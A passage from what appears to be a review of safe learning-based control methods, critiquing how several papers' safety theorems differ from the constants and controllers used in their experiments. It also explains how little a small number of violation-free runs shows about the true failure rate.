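| Tomashevskiy | Calibration episodes and future driving | The forecast horizon | Situations like those in the training and calibration data | Predictable changes of context, calibrated regions, valid distance predictions |

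### Constants in the proofs and in the experiments

Even an accurate summary of a theorem can mislead if the experiments test a different controller. The error bound of Koller and colleagues multiplies the posterior standard deviation by

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where B is the limit on the RKHS norm, λ is here the scale of the noise, and γ is the maximum information gain. In the experiments, they call the theoretical value potentially conservative and use β = 2 instead.

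In the braking example, choosing β = 2 instead of the value from the theorem's formula raises the permitted entry speed from 16.6 to 23.7 m/s, but the theorem then no longer applies. With 25 measurements at 10 °C, a norm limit of 2.3, a δ of 5 per cent and the earlier limit on γ, the formula gives β = 16.5 and a margin of 3.24 m/s². SafeOpt with β = 2 was unsafe in some runs.

Koller and colleagues disclose the change in the section on experiments. But in the abstract they describe "provably accurate confidence intervals" and then an evaluation of "the resulting algorithm", so a reader would assume that the tested version has these intervals. They also design the backup controller from the true equations of the simulated system, which a real user would not have. They limit the model to 150 measurements, whereas the theorem's bound is for a model that uses all the measurements.

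Zhao and colleagues follow their theory most closely in the robot-arm experiment. They refine the grid until it meets the theorem's condition, which takes 2,516 samples, and compute the multiplier from the uniform bound. They then test the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must complete tasks without entering hazardous areas. These systems have too many dimensions for the grid, so they replace the Gaussian process with a neural-network approximation.

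The paper states that the safety guarantee is then lost. A page later, it says that the low number of violations in Safety Gym agrees with the forward-invariance theorem's guarantee. The theorem does not apply to these results, so they cannot support it, though they may show that the method works well in practice.

The theorem of Wabersich and colleagues allows a nonlinear system as long as a computed set contains the model error with the required probability. However, their method for computing this set assumes that the true system is linear with unknown parameters. The car in their simulation is nonlinear, since its turning rate depends on the speed multiplied by the tangent of the steering angle, so the 98 per cent level is unproven for this car. The filter may still work well, because its margins may be large enough to cover the error from assuming a linear system.

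Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem assumes a calibrated multiplier, but their algorithm computes the size of the ellipsoids from the normal distribution. In their largest experiment, a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the permitted risk per step is one in 10,000, so the algorithm uses ellipsoids that extend 3.72 standard deviations in each direction. They write that these ellipsoids contain the trajectory with probability 1 − 0.0001. However, a normally distributed state with 11 variables has a 24 per cent chance of being outside such an ellipsoid, even at a single step.

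This does not mean the robot has a 24 per cent risk. For a single flat constraint, such as a height limit, a margin of 3.72 standard deviations keeps the risk at one in 10,000. But a recovery has up to 100 steps and may involve several constraints, so its total risk is higher than the risk at one step unless the failures coincide.

The stated risk levels are also slightly inconsistent. For the hopping robot, a risk of one in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps gives the listed bound of 0.90. For a cart that balances a pole, the table's caption gives a risk of one in 100,000 per step. Episodes appear from the results to last 200 steps, so the bound would be 0.998. The listed bound is 0.98, which matches a risk of one in 10,000 per step.

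Tomashevskiy's method sets the radius of its uncertainty regions from recent prediction errors one episode ahead, but uses the same radius for predictions ten or more episodes ahead. This works only if the network correctly predicts how much its own uncertainty grows. If a one-dimensional context follows a random walk and the predicted uncertainty does not grow, a region with 90 per cent coverage for the next episode has only about 40 per cent coverage ten episodes ahead. The errors are also measured against the context that the first network extracts, so the calibration does not detect mistakes in that extraction.

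### Three overstatements and their corrections

The readings contain three kinds of overstatement, and each needs only a slightly longer sentence to correct it.

A per-step result can be described as a claim about safety throughout operation, as with the "probabilistic forward invariance" of Zhao and colleagues. Their theorem as written supports the statement "If the safety index is zero or less now, it remains so at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ." With the uniform bound from the arm experiment, they could instead write "With probability at least 1 − δ over the prior, the system never leaves the safe set."

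A paper can also describe a conditional result as an unconditional guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli claim strict safety at every time step. They could instead write, "If the learned model is calibrated and its predictions are nearly normal, a run of T steps stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε; before calibration, violations can occur." If they also have a proven value for δ, they should report it next to ε.

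Readers can mistake a hand-picked multiplier for a certified bound. Koller and colleagues disclose later in their paper that they changed the multiplier, so the only problem is that their abstract doesn't mention it. A corrected sentence would read, "We prove safety for a multiplier computed from a norm limit, and test the controller with a fixed multiplier of 2, for which we have no proof." The same sentence would suit the many applications of SafeOpt with a fixed β.

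### What zero violations show

When the constants in an experiment differ from those in the theorem, the observed results are the only direct evidence about the tested controller. Researchers often observe no violations, but how much this shows depends on the number of independent runs.

If the true violation rate is p, the probability of observing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, zero violations rule out every rate for which this probability is below 5 per cent. The highest rate that remains possible is

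1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n when n is large.

| Independent runs without a violation | Highest violation rate compatible with this, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

This limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Twenty safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of 14 per cent, but they do not suggest that the rate is that high.

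Goodall and Belardinelli average their results over five independent training runs. For the hopping robot, the theoretical limit on the risk of a violation is 10 per cent. If each run had exactly that risk, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that all five were safe. The perfect score is therefore compatible with the theorem but hardly tests it. Testing each trained controller in many more episodes would give a tighter limit for those five controllers, but little information about the next one trained.

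The hopping robot's score also doesn't measure the learned policy's performance, because the shield intervened at every step and the backup controller chose every action. Goodall and Belardinelli report this and conclude that the method's practical performance depends critically on the backup controller.

Counting time steps instead of runs can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The arm simulation of Zhao and colleagues has 2,000 steps of one millisecond each, so it covers two seconds. Consecutive states are almost identical, so if one is safe, the next probably is too. The paper shows two such runs. On their own, two safe runs are compatible with a violation rate of up to 78 per cent per run.

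Runs can also share a source of error. Wabersich and colleagues show 30 learning episodes in which the car stays on the road with the filter. If we treat these episodes as independent, the violation rate for this car and this filter is at most 9.5 per cent per episode. The filter's model comes from a single 30-second recording, so the episodes do not test how often another recording would lead to a worse model, a risk that part of the stated 2 per cent covers.

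Comparisons with other controllers provide better evidence. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's navigation tasks, an algorithm that only penalises violations scored zero for safety at the end of training, while the shielded agent had a perfect score. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It shows that the shield prevents many violations in this task, but five runs are too few to show that the remaining risk is as low as 2 per cent.

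Larger samples would narrow the limits, but only for the simulated systems. The researchers choose the masses, the friction and the noise distribution, often to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Ten thousand safe runs with normally distributed noise limit the violation rate to 0.03 per cent for that noise, but give no limit for a real robot whose sensor occasionally produces much larger errors.
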